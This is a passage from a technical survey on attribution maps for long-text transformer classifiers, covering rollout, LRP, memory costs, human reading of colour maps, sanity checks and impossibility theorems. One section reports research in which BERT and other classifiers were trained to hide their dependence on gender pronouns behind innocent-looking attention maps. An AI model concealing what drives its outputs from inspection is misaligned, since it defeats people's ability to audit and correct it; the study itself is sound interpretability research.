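Longformer processes the whole text in one pass. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) gives each token an attention window of $w$ tokens, half on each side, so for a text of $n$ tokens the computation grows with $n\times w$ instead of $n^2$. The pretrained model has a window of 512 and takes 4,096 tokens. For classification, [CLS] has global attention, so it attends to every token and every token attends to it. Global attention has its own query, key and value matrices.

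Later encoders such as ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, 2025), alternate between full and local attention. Perełkiewicz and colleagues kept this layout for their Polish versions, with full attention in every third layer and a 128-token window in the others. *NeoMME* (September 2026) accepts up to 16,384 tokens and uses full attention in every sixth layer and in the last. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) uses a ModernBERT that accepts up to 32,768 tokens, and splits longer inputs into chunks that overlap by 128 tokens.

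In a local layer of ModernBERT, the [CLS] row covers only [CLS] and the next 64 tokens, which is 0.8 per cent of an 8,192-token text. Raw attention from such a layer would colour only the first few lines, so a user has to find out which layers are global before choosing one.

### Counting the paths

Rollout adds up paths from [CLS] in the last layer down to the input tokens. With full attention, every step of a path can go anywhere. With a window of $w$, a step covers at most $w/2$ positions, so after $L$ local layers a path has moved at most

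$$L\times\frac{w}{2}$$

positions in either direction. For 12 layers and a window of 512, this is 3,072. Without global attention, roughly the last 1,000 tokens of a 4,096-token document would have no path to [CLS] at the start, and their rollout scores would be zero.

A small example shows the effect on the whole map. The model has three layers and a window that reaches one token to each side, and its input is [CLS] and six tokens. Every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to, and rollout averages these weights with the residual connection. Each cell gives the number of paths and the resulting score.

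| Position | Window only | Window and global [CLS] | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 4 paths, 0.512 | 29 paths, 0.305 | 49 paths, 0.250 |
| 1 | 5 paths, 0.394 | 14 paths, 0.106 | 49 paths, 0.125 |
| 2 | 3 paths, 0.087 | 18 paths, 0.123 | 49 paths, 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 path, 0.007 | 19 paths, 0.118 | 49 paths, 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 paths, 0 | 19 paths, 0.118 | 49 paths, 0.125 |
| 5 | 0 paths, 0 | 18 paths, 0.123 | 49 paths, 0.125 |
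| 6 | 0 paths, 0 | 14 paths, 0.106 | 49 paths, 0.125 |

Each position here gives equal weight to every token it attends to, so all differences between the six words' scores come from the attention pattern. With the window alone, the scores fall quickly and are zero after position 3. The zeros are correct because a token without a path to [CLS] cannot change the logit, and LRP would give the same zeros. The decline in the other scores is less certain because it depends on rollout's assumptions about what each layer passes on. Making [CLS] global brings the scores close to those for full attention.

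Trained models rely heavily on these global connections. Beltagy and colleagues tested a question-answering model in which the question and candidate answers had global attention. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points when they removed the separate matrices for global attention, and by 8.3 points when they removed both the matrices and the global attention. In ModernBERT, the full-attention layers connect distant positions. Between two of these layers, information can move only 2 × 64 = 128 positions.

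Window size seems to matter less for classification. When Dai and colleagues cut Longformer's window from 512 to 32 on the discharge summaries, micro F1 on the development set fell only from 68.5 to 67.9. Smaller windows mix fewer neighbours into each vector, which could make the last layer's [CLS] row a better guide to individual words. But every token also receives [CLS]'s summary of the text in every layer, so some mixing remains.

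Sparse attention poses no special problem for LRP, which passes relevance along whatever connections exist, but the other new parts of these encoders do. ModernBERT's feed-forward layers multiply two branches together, which BERT's LRP rules do not cover. AttnLRP would split the relevance equally between the branches, whereas treating one branch as a constant would give all of it to the other. NeoMME also adds a learned vector for each input word to the value vectors in its first and last full-attention layers. A word can therefore enter the network in the last layer without passing through the layers below, and LRP code that collects relevance only at the bottom of the network would miss this contribution.

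### Memory and time at 512 and 8,192 tokens

The next table assumes a model the size of BERT-base, with full attention in all 12 layers and four bytes per number. BERT cannot process 8,192 tokens, so the right-hand column shows what a version that accepts longer inputs would need.

| What the method stores or runs | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 attention matrices | 0.15 GB | 38.7 GB |
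| 12 matrices, averaged over heads | 0.013 GB | 3.2 GB |
| One vector per token in each of 12 layers | 0.019 GB | 0.30 GB |
| Model runs for leave-one-out | 511 | 8,191 |

From 512 to 8,192 tokens, the attention matrices grow 256-fold and the token vectors 16-fold. A backward pass has to keep perhaps ten to twenty sets of token vectors per layer, so it would need a few gigabytes at 8,192 tokens, but only if the software never stores the attention matrices. Flash Attention 2, which *vLLM Semantic Router* uses, avoids storing them and reduces attention memory from order $n^2$ to order $n$.

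A user who wants raw attention or rollout has to switch such software off, because it never produces the complete attention matrices. CP-LRP can in principle run with it on, because treating the attention weights as constants is the same as blocking the gradient at the queries and keys, and the software already computes the gradient for the values. TransAtt is the most demanding method because it needs the weights, their gradients and their relevance, which would take 116 GB to hold at once.

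Rollout has a trade-off between memory and time. At 8,192 tokens, computing only the [CLS] row takes about 67 million multiplications per layer. This computation starts from the last layer, so the program must store or recompute the matrices of the layers below it. Multiplying the full matrices from the first layer up stores only a running product, but takes about 550 billion multiplications per layer. A backward pass usually takes about as long as two forward passes, regardless of the text's length.

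Measurements fit these estimates. Dai and colleagues trained Longformer on two texts at a time with a window of 512 tokens. Longformer used 6.6 GB of memory for texts of 1,024 tokens and 19.4 GB for texts of 4,096, while their chunk model used 4.7 and 12.2 GB. Training includes a backward pass and other steps, so a gradient-based form of LRP should fit on the same hardware.

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb et al., 2023) measured TransAtt's memory use on generative models with 128 to 1,024 tokens. TransAtt needed more than twice the memory of a plain forward pass and, with the larger models, ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU. The paper's own method, AtMan, suppresses one token at a time and needs almost no extra memory. It took about ten times as long as TransAtt in a test with images and short prompts, but its runs are independent and can be split across machines.

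### Film reviews with marked evidence

In 2020, Chefer and colleagues published the most direct comparison of raw attention, rollout, LRP and TransAtt on longer texts, which is also one of the earliest. They fine-tuned BERT-base on 1,600 film reviews from the ERASER benchmark, in which annotators had marked the passages that justify the label, and tested on another 200. For each method, they took the highest-scoring 10 to 80 tokens, in steps of 10, and calculated the F1 score between these and the marked tokens.

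TransAtt scored highest at every cut-off. Chefer and colleagues plot the results as curves, which all rise with the number of selected tokens. Much of that rise comes from how F1 is calculated, so only the gaps between the methods are informative. In a 686-word review with 55 marked words, a perfect method that may choose only 10 words reaches an F1 of 2 × 10/(10 + 55) = 0.31. With 80 words it reaches 0.81. Random choices would also improve, from about 0.02 to 0.09.

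Reviews of this kind are usually longer than BERT's input limit, so for most reviews the scores cover only the opening, and a verdict in the last paragraph would often get no score. Chefer and colleagues left ERASER's question-answering and entailment tasks for future work because the inputs exceed this limit.

The benchmark also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Chefer and colleagues point out that partial LRP's failure to separate the classes helped its score, because annotators tend to mark complete sentences, including both positive and negative words. Rollout mostly highlighted [SEP]. The full LRP in this comparison uses the older rules, so the result does not apply to CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

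In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) also used film reviews with marked evidence, but gave the classifier the whole text. The reviews averaged 686 words, and 73 per cent had more than 512. As a baseline, they took the [CLS] row of Longformer's last attention layer and marked the top-scoring tokens, matching the share of tokens marked to the usual share of evidence in a review.

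Their other methods add a soft attention layer on top of the transformer. This layer gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and the document vector is the average of the token vectors weighted by these scores. Training uses only document labels. In the weighted version, the extra training signal applies only to the highest and lowest scores in each document. In the ranked version, it pushes the top scores, a fixed share of the total, towards the document's label and the rest towards zero. The last method runs RoBERTa on each sentence separately and then applies the ranked layer to all the tokens together.

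The table gives token-level F1 and mean average precision (MAP), both in per cent, for evidence in positive and in negative reviews.

| Method | Positive, F1 | Positive, MAP | Negative, F1 | Negative, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Longformer, raw attention | 5.9 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Longformer, weighted soft attention | 6.9 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Longformer, ranked soft attention | 14.1 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 16.4 |
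| RoBERTa by sentence, ranked soft attention | 25.5 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In Bujel and colleagues' experiments, raw attention from Longformer was no better than random scores, and it ranked the evidence slightly worse than chance on all four datasets. They suspect that one reason is that the weights must add up to 1 over the whole document, which leaves few tokens with high scores. That cannot explain the low MAP, which depends only on the order of the tokens.

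The F1 comparison is somewhat unfair to raw attention. The positive-evidence dataset also contains negative reviews, in which no token counts as evidence. Raw attention marks the same share of tokens in every review, so about half of its marks must be wrong, whereas soft attention can leave a review unmarked. A perfect ranking would still have scored far above 5.9.

Weighted soft attention failed differently, giving most tokens a score close to 1. It found 92 per cent of the evidence in positive reviews because it marked nearly everything. On average, only about 5 per cent of tokens received a training signal in each pass through the data.

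The gap between the last two rows is the most informative result here, because both use the ranked layer. With RoBERTa, a token's vector contains information only from its own sentence, while with Longformer it can contain information from the whole review. RoBERTa's advantage agrees with the finding that attention identifies words better when the vectors are less mixed. However, the two models differ in other ways, and the advantage disappeared on two sets of learners' essays, where the evidence consisted of grammatical errors. Longformer had an F1 of 22.2 on one set and 19.1 on the other, compared with 21.1 and 20.4 for RoBERTa. The essays were shorter than the reviews, but the kind of evidence was also different, so length may not be the cause.

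Reading by sentence made the classifier less accurate, with a document-level F1 of 91.9 and 90.8 on the two review datasets, against 94.4 and 94.6 for the Longformer with raw attention. Its explanations are more convincing, but it is unknown whether they are also more faithful, because Bujel and colleagues tested only agreement with annotators.

### How length weakens the tests

A long review may contain ten words that praise a film. Removing one of them changes the classifier's output little while the other nine remain, and the effect of removing any single word shrinks as the number of such words grows. This also affects deletion curves, which may stay level until the method has removed most of the ten.

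The effect of removing one token from a long document can be too small to compute. If 1,000 tokens contribute equally to a logit of 5, removing one should lower it by 0.005. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run transformers, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart. Rounding would usually hide the change, and an effect that does appear may be rounding error. Leave-one-out on long texts therefore needs at least 32-bit arithmetic.

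As a text gets longer, relevant tokens receive a smaller share of the attention. Suppose that ten relevant tokens each get ten times the attention of an ordinary token, which corresponds to a score 2.3 higher before the softmax. Together they receive 71 per cent of the attention in a text of 50 tokens but 1.2 per cent in a text of 8,192 tokens, although their score advantage is the same. In the longer text, a few heavily attended separators can then dominate the colour scale.

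Most deletion tests also remove a fixed share of the tokens. A step of 10 per cent removes one word from a short sentence but 819 tokens from a text of 8,192. At that step, a method that ranks the decisive word first gets the same result as one that ranks it 800th. Removing only the top 1, 5 or 20 tokens would separate the two methods, but might produce no measurable drop on redundant texts.

AtMan deals with redundancy by suppressing similar tokens together. For a chosen token, it multiplies the match scores in every layer and head by 0.1 and measures how much less likely the output becomes. It also partly suppresses all tokens whose input vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the chosen one. This could suppress *excellent* and *superb* together, but words with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors. On question-answering passages of about 150 tokens, AtMan had a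 mean average precision of 73.7 per cent, against 72.7 for TransAtt and 51.7 for gradient × input.

Multiplying a match by 0.1 moves it towards zero, so a positive match loses weight (2 becomes 0.2) but a negative match gains weight (−2 becomes −0.2). AtMan therefore partly measures the effect of increasing attention to a token rather than reducing it.

### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

Using sentences as the unit reduces many of these problems. A document of 8,192 tokens might have 300 sentences, so leave-one-out would take 301 runs instead of 8,191, and each effect would be larger. Removing a whole sentence also leaves a more natural text than removing scattered words. Deiseroth and colleagues similarly split the input at common delimiters and suppressed one passage at a time. This needed far fewer runs, and they describe the resulting explanations as "more human".

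Token scores can also be combined into sentence scores, but summing and averaging can rank sentences differently. Suppose a 4-token sentence has a total relevance of 1.2 and a 30-token sentence has 1.5. The long sentence ranks first by sum, but the short one ranks first by average, at 0.30 against 0.05. With LRP, the sum has a clear meaning because it is the sentence's share of the logit, whereas with rollout it favours long sentences even if every token gets the same score.

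Signed relevance scores can cancel when they are summed over a sentence. In "The acting is superb but the plot is dull", *superb* might have a relevance of 2 and *dull* −2, so the sentence scores zero, as a neutral sentence about the running time would. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately avoids this. Redundancy between sentences remains a problem, because if the introduction and the conclusion both state the verdict, removing either one may not change the classifier's output.

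Explanations often agree better with human annotations when scored by sentence, because annotators mark whole sentences. A method that picks one relevant word in a marked sentence and a method that picks eleven irrelevant words in it can both get a perfect score. Agreement at sentence level is therefore an even weaker sign of faithfulness than agreement at token level.

Using natural units such as paragraphs for the map is safer than building the classifier around them. Dai and colleagues found that splitting documents by paragraph instead of by a fixed length did not improve results on the court cases and made them substantially worse on the discharge summaries.

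### The missing comparison on legal and clinical texts

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare attention rollout with CP-LRP or AttnLRP on a classifier of long legal or clinical documents, although specialist journals in law and medicine may contain one. Mihaila's broad comparison, published in January 2026, covers thirteen existing methods but only short texts. The 2025 work on predicting statutes gives attention scores to whole sentences, which is the right scale for court cases. The closest evidence comparing LRP with rollout is still the IMDB results, which come from BERT classifiers with a limit of 512 tokens.

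A direct test is possible because the human-rights cases are public and Longformer and ModernBERT can process most of them without truncation. A researcher could fine-tune one of these models, score sentences with each method, and remove the top 1, 3 and 10. The test would also need to remove random sentences of the same total length as a control, because removing long sentences causes larger drops whatever they contain. Repeating the test with each case cut to 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens would show whether rollout falls further behind as texts grow, as theory predicts for deep models with long inputs.

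## What a coloured attribution map can and cannot show

Attribution methods return numbers, which most people see only after software has turned them into colours. How the software assigns those colours can change which words stand out, even if the scores stay the same.

### From scores to colour

Suppose a BERT classifier labels the review "A joyless film saved by its cast" as negative, with a logit of 1.5, and LRP gives the tokens the invented scores below. Words missing from the table score zero. One display adds up the scores of each word's pieces, keeps the signs, includes the special tokens and divides everything by the largest absolute value, 0.9. Another takes absolute values, colours each word by its highest-scoring piece, leaves out [CLS] and [SEP], and divides by 1.4.

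| Word or token | Score | Signed display | Unsigned display |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.9 | 1.00 | left out |
| *joyless* | *joy* −0.8, *##less* 1.4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| *film* | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| *saved* | −0.7 | −0.78 | 0.50 |
| *cast* | −0.2 | −0.22 | 0.14 |
| [SEP] | 0.8 | 0.89 | left out |

The signed and unsigned displays both follow correctly from the same scores. In the signed display, [CLS] has the strongest colour, and *saved* is darker than *joyless* but in the opposite colour. In the unsigned display, *joyless* dominates and *saved* looks like further evidence for "negative".

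Leaving out the special tokens also hides the fact that all of the positive logit comes from [CLS] and [SEP]. The scores of the actual words add up to −0.2, a warning sign that a reader can't see in the unsigned display.

Rescaling each text to its own maximum gives a text whose highest score is 0.03 the same full colour as one whose highest score is 3, so readers cannot tell a strong result from a negligible one. Using one scale for all texts, with a legend, avoids this, although a few extreme scores can then leave most texts almost white.

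### How people read the colours

Even a carefully designed display can mislead. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 coloured review sentences to each of 50 crowdworkers. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours represented random scores, so the words' real importance could not influence the ratings.

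Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in long sentences and higher for words with strong sentiment. Some workers seem to have rated how important a word would have been to them, rather than how much it affected the model's output. One gave a strongly coloured full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. Others treated very pale words as uncoloured.

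The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 participants and in an English study with 60 participants that used integrated gradients instead of random scores. In the English study, replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length but not most of the other distortions. Schuff and colleagues also adjusted the colours to compensate for the expected errors. This removed a drift in the ratings during the experiment but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

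The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. For *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, a moderately coloured word such as *York* seemed more important if *New* before it had a stronger colour, but less important if the strongly coloured neighbour was outside the phrase. With scores from a real model, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead. The direction of the effect may therefore be hard to predict, and Jacovi and colleagues present their study only as proof that such effects exist.

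### Four claims about a highlighted word

A reader who sees *joyless* in strong colour might draw any of four conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What the map alone supports | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The method gave *joyless* the highest score | The claim itself, if the reader knows the display choices | Look at the raw scores |
| Removing *joyless* would lower the logit | A prediction, unless the scores are leave-one-out effects | Remove the word and run the model |
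| The model uses the word for the reason a person would | A guess | Vary the word's meaning and context |
| The word, or what it describes, causes an outcome in the world | Nothing | A causal study of that outcome |

Most attribution maps do not support the claim about removal, because the methods that produce them do not remove any tokens. In the earlier three-token example, CP-LRP gave the comma a small positive score, but removing the comma tripled the logit. Even a leave-one-out map shows only the effect of the kind of removal it used.

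Even if a removal test shows that the classifier depends on *joyless*, it does not show why. The classifier might depend on the word because it criticises the film, or because it appeared mostly in negative reviews in the training data. Adding "The heroine escapes her joyless childhood" to a positive review would help distinguish these explanations. This sentence does not criticise the film, so a large rise in the logit for "negative" would suggest that the classifier reacts to the word wherever it occurs.

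Claims about the world need evidence from outside the model. Suppose a classifier reads hospital notes to predict which patients will die, and the map highlights *morphine*. Deleting the word from a note may lower the predicted risk, but that does not show that withholding the drug would lower the patient's actual risk. Doctors often give morphine to people who are already dying, so the word can predict death well even if the drug has no effect on survival.

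Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have made this mistake, for example by reading a feature's score as its importance for the underlying phenomenon. They also object to statements that a feature "caused the prediction". They are right about a score on its own, but a test that removes the feature can support such a statement, provided the statement is about the model's output and says what replaced the feature.

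### Low attention on words that decide the prediction

A pale word is no safer to interpret than a dark one. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to depend on certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training loss,

$$-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{\top}m)$$

where $\alpha^{\top}m$ is the total attention on the chosen words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 2.3 if these words receive 90 per cent of the attention, but only 0.01 if they receive 1 per cent.

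One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with labels taken directly from the pronouns. With ordinary training, BERT was 100 per cent accurate and gave the pronouns 80.8 per cent of the [CLS] token's attention, averaged over heads. With the penalty, the pronouns' share fell below 0.001 per cent, but accuracy was still 99.9 per cent. A BERT trained without the pronouns was only 72.8 per cent accurate, so the model trained with the penalty must still have depended on them.

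Pruthi and colleagues found that simpler models got around the penalty in two ways. A recurrent network passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. It stayed more than 99 per cent accurate even when the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero. A model with no connections between words before the attention layer made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset their small attention weights. Multiplying attention weights by vector lengths could reveal the longer vectors, but not information that has moved to another position.

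These models show that a developer who wants to hide a classifier's dependence on gender could produce an innocent-looking attention map. They were deliberately manipulated, so they do not show how often ordinary training has the same effect. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which discriminatory models also produced harmless-looking explanations under two other methods, which query the model with altered inputs.

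### Whether the map changes with the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing attribution maps by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output down. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, applied this check to integrated gradients on a BERT sentiment classifier. After they randomised the top layer, the new maps had little in common with the original, and the median similarity stayed near zero as they randomised lower layers. On an image classifier, maps from the usual form of integrated gradients kept much of the picture's structure. They suggest that text maps change more because each token's score sums many vector entries, whose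 positive and negative values cancel out.

Raw attention and rollout always fail the first step of this check on BERT. Both use only attention weights from layers before the classification layer, so randomising that layer can reverse the predicted label without changing either map.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it completely. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that pure noise scores almost perfectly on the usual similarity measure, because two random maps have nothing in common. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, several versions of LRP did worse on the check than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but did much better than those methods when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

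They give two reasons why a faithful map should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers. If the lower layers ignore an input feature, no set of weights in the upper layers can make that feature matter. Residual connections also carry information past a randomised layer. In one image network, the logits before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated. BERT also has residual connections, so a moderate similarity between its maps would not be enough to reject a method. Neither paper tested LRP or rollout on a text classifier.

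### What the impossibility theorems cover

There are also mathematical limits on what scores can reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a set of baseline inputs $\mu$:

$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

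An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose that someone wants to use a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The main theorem states that for any rule based only on the scores of a complete and linear method,

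$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed success rate when one description is true, and specificity is its guaranteed success rate when the other is true. No such rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the region in question. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

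In an example with one feature, $x$ is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Model A computes $2x$, and model B computes $6x-8\max(0,x-0.5)$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Effect of a small increase from 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP, epsilon rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | Output rises | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | Output falls | 2 | −2 |

A complete method has to give the feature a score of 2 in both models, although increasing the feature slightly has opposite effects on their outputs. LRP separates the two models here because model B contains a bias, which absorbs the remaining relevance of 4. But LRP does not correctly measure the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline value. This replacement lowers the output of both models by 2, as integrated gradients indicates.

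Removing a word is more like going from 1 to 0 than making a small change at 1, so the theorem does not rule out using a complete method to predict the effect of replacing a word with the baseline. But completeness does not guarantee a correct prediction when words interact, as *excellent* and *superb* do.

The proof assumes continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that it would also work for discrete features with more than a few values. They also extend the result to groups of features, so it can apply to the 768 entries of a token's input vector.

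LRP does not meet the theorem's definitions. Its scores add up to the output, minus what the biases and the softmax absorb, with no baseline subtracted. It can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, whereas the theorem assumes that scores depend only on the function. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as complete because it conserves relevance, but this is a looser sense of the word. They also summarise the theorem as a limit on all attribution methods, which is more than Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

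Rollout does not meet the definitions either, since its scores add up to 1 whatever the output is. Reversing the sign of every weight and bias in the classification layer reverses the sign of every logit but leaves the rollout map unchanged, so one cannot determine from the map which of the two classifiers produced it.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all allowed models, so trained classifiers might be easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight tabular or image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every test of whether the output would rise with a feature or react to it at all. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The experiments did not include text classifiers.

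Two other impossibility results concern features that tend to occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make individual scores fail, even for very simple functions, and that scores for groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (covering all the features) at once. For example, if *excellent* and *superb* always appear together in the training data, one training run may produce a classifier that depends on *excellent*, and another an equally accurate one that depends on *superb*. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two classifiers. A map can still be faithful to one classifier, but this result is a reason not to treat that map as a description of the task.

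### Maps as a source of hypotheses

A map can still highlight a suspicious word that nobody would have thought to check. Kadem and Zheng see pictures of attention as a way to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

In a study by Pruthi and colleagues, attention maps exposed a shortcut in a text classifier. The researchers trained recurrent networks to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, after removing most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data so that gender would become a useful clue. Three graduate students then looked at attention maps for 50 predictions and judged whether gender had influenced each one. They said it had for 66 per cent of the predictions with ordinary attention but for none with the manipulated attention, although that model also used gender.

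The ordinary model as a whole did rely on gender, as suspected. Its accuracy was 96.4 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for a model trained on biographies without gender words. But the question mentioned gender, so the students knew what to look for, and nobody checked whether gender had influenced the particular predictions they marked. The study therefore supports using maps to look for shortcuts, but not to rule them out.

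Sarpong and Commey recommend a more controlled test, using a protocol by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers plant a shortcut, a known clue to the label, in the training texts, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. A method that misses the planted shortcut is a poor choice for finding unknown ones.

### Testing one highlighted word

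Suppose that LRP highlights *joyless* in a 200-word review that a classifier labels negative. The following procedure tests whether the classifier depends on it.

1. Fix the intervention before running the test. For example, replace *joyless* with [MASK] and record the change in the logit for "negative". Choosing the replacement afterwards makes it easy to pick whichever one confirms the map.
2. Compare the result with random words. Mask 99 other words from the same review, one at a time. If five of them lower the logit by at least as much as *joyless* does, it is in the top 6 per cent. The random words should have a similar number of word pieces, since masking two tokens may do more damage than masking one. This comparison is circular if the map itself shows leave-one-out effects.
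3. Test groups. If the review also contains *tedious*, mask the two words together as well, because they may be able to replace each other, like *excellent* and *superb*. Compare the pair with random pairs, because removing two words usually has a larger effect than removing one.
4. Use natural replacements. A synonym should preserve the prediction if the classifier uses the word's meaning, and an opposite should change it. Neutral words show what happens without the criticism in an otherwise normal sentence.
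5. Report the spread. Give the result for every replacement, and repeat the test on other reviews that contain the word. If the claim is about classifiers trained on this data in general, also repeat it on several training runs.

The results for one review might look like this:

| What takes the place of *joyless* | Fall in the logit for "negative" |
|---|---|
| [MASK] | 1.1 |
| Nothing, with the word hidden by the attention mask | 0.8 |
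| *long* | 0.9 |
| *cheerless* | 0.1 |
| *joyful* | 2.7 |

Hiding the word or replacing it with a neutral one lowers the logit by 0.8 to 1.1, so the conclusion that the classifier depends on the word holds for each of these forms of removal. Replacing it with *cheerless* has only a small effect, which suggests that the classifier responds to the meaning rather than the exact word. Averaging all five results would give 1.1, the same as [MASK] alone, and hide this difference. Liu and colleagues' averages over three forms of removal have the same drawback.

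The test is only reproducible if readers know how the researcher made the map. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution scores. Here it is with example entries for a CP-LRP map:

| Item to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | BERT-base fine-tuned on film reviews; logit for "negative" |
| Features and display | Word pieces added up; signs kept; [CLS] and [SEP] shown; one colour scale for all texts |
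| Baseline | None for the map; [MASK] for the removal test |
| Meaning of a missing feature | The word's pieces replaced, with the text length unchanged |
| Path or sampling method | No path; epsilon rule, with attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviations held constant |
| Mathematical properties | Conserves relevance except for biases and $\varepsilon$; can differ between networks that compute the same function |
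| Approximation and randomness | Value of $\varepsilon$; random seed for choosing the comparison words |
| Randomisation check | Similarity of the maps after randomising each layer |
| Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency; change in the map after small changes to the input vectors |
| Known failure modes | Redundant words; wrong signs for tokens with high attention |

Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an established standard. It does not require a comparison with random words or a check of how readers understand the colours, so a study could report all ten items even if its map highlights a word that matters no more than its neighbours.
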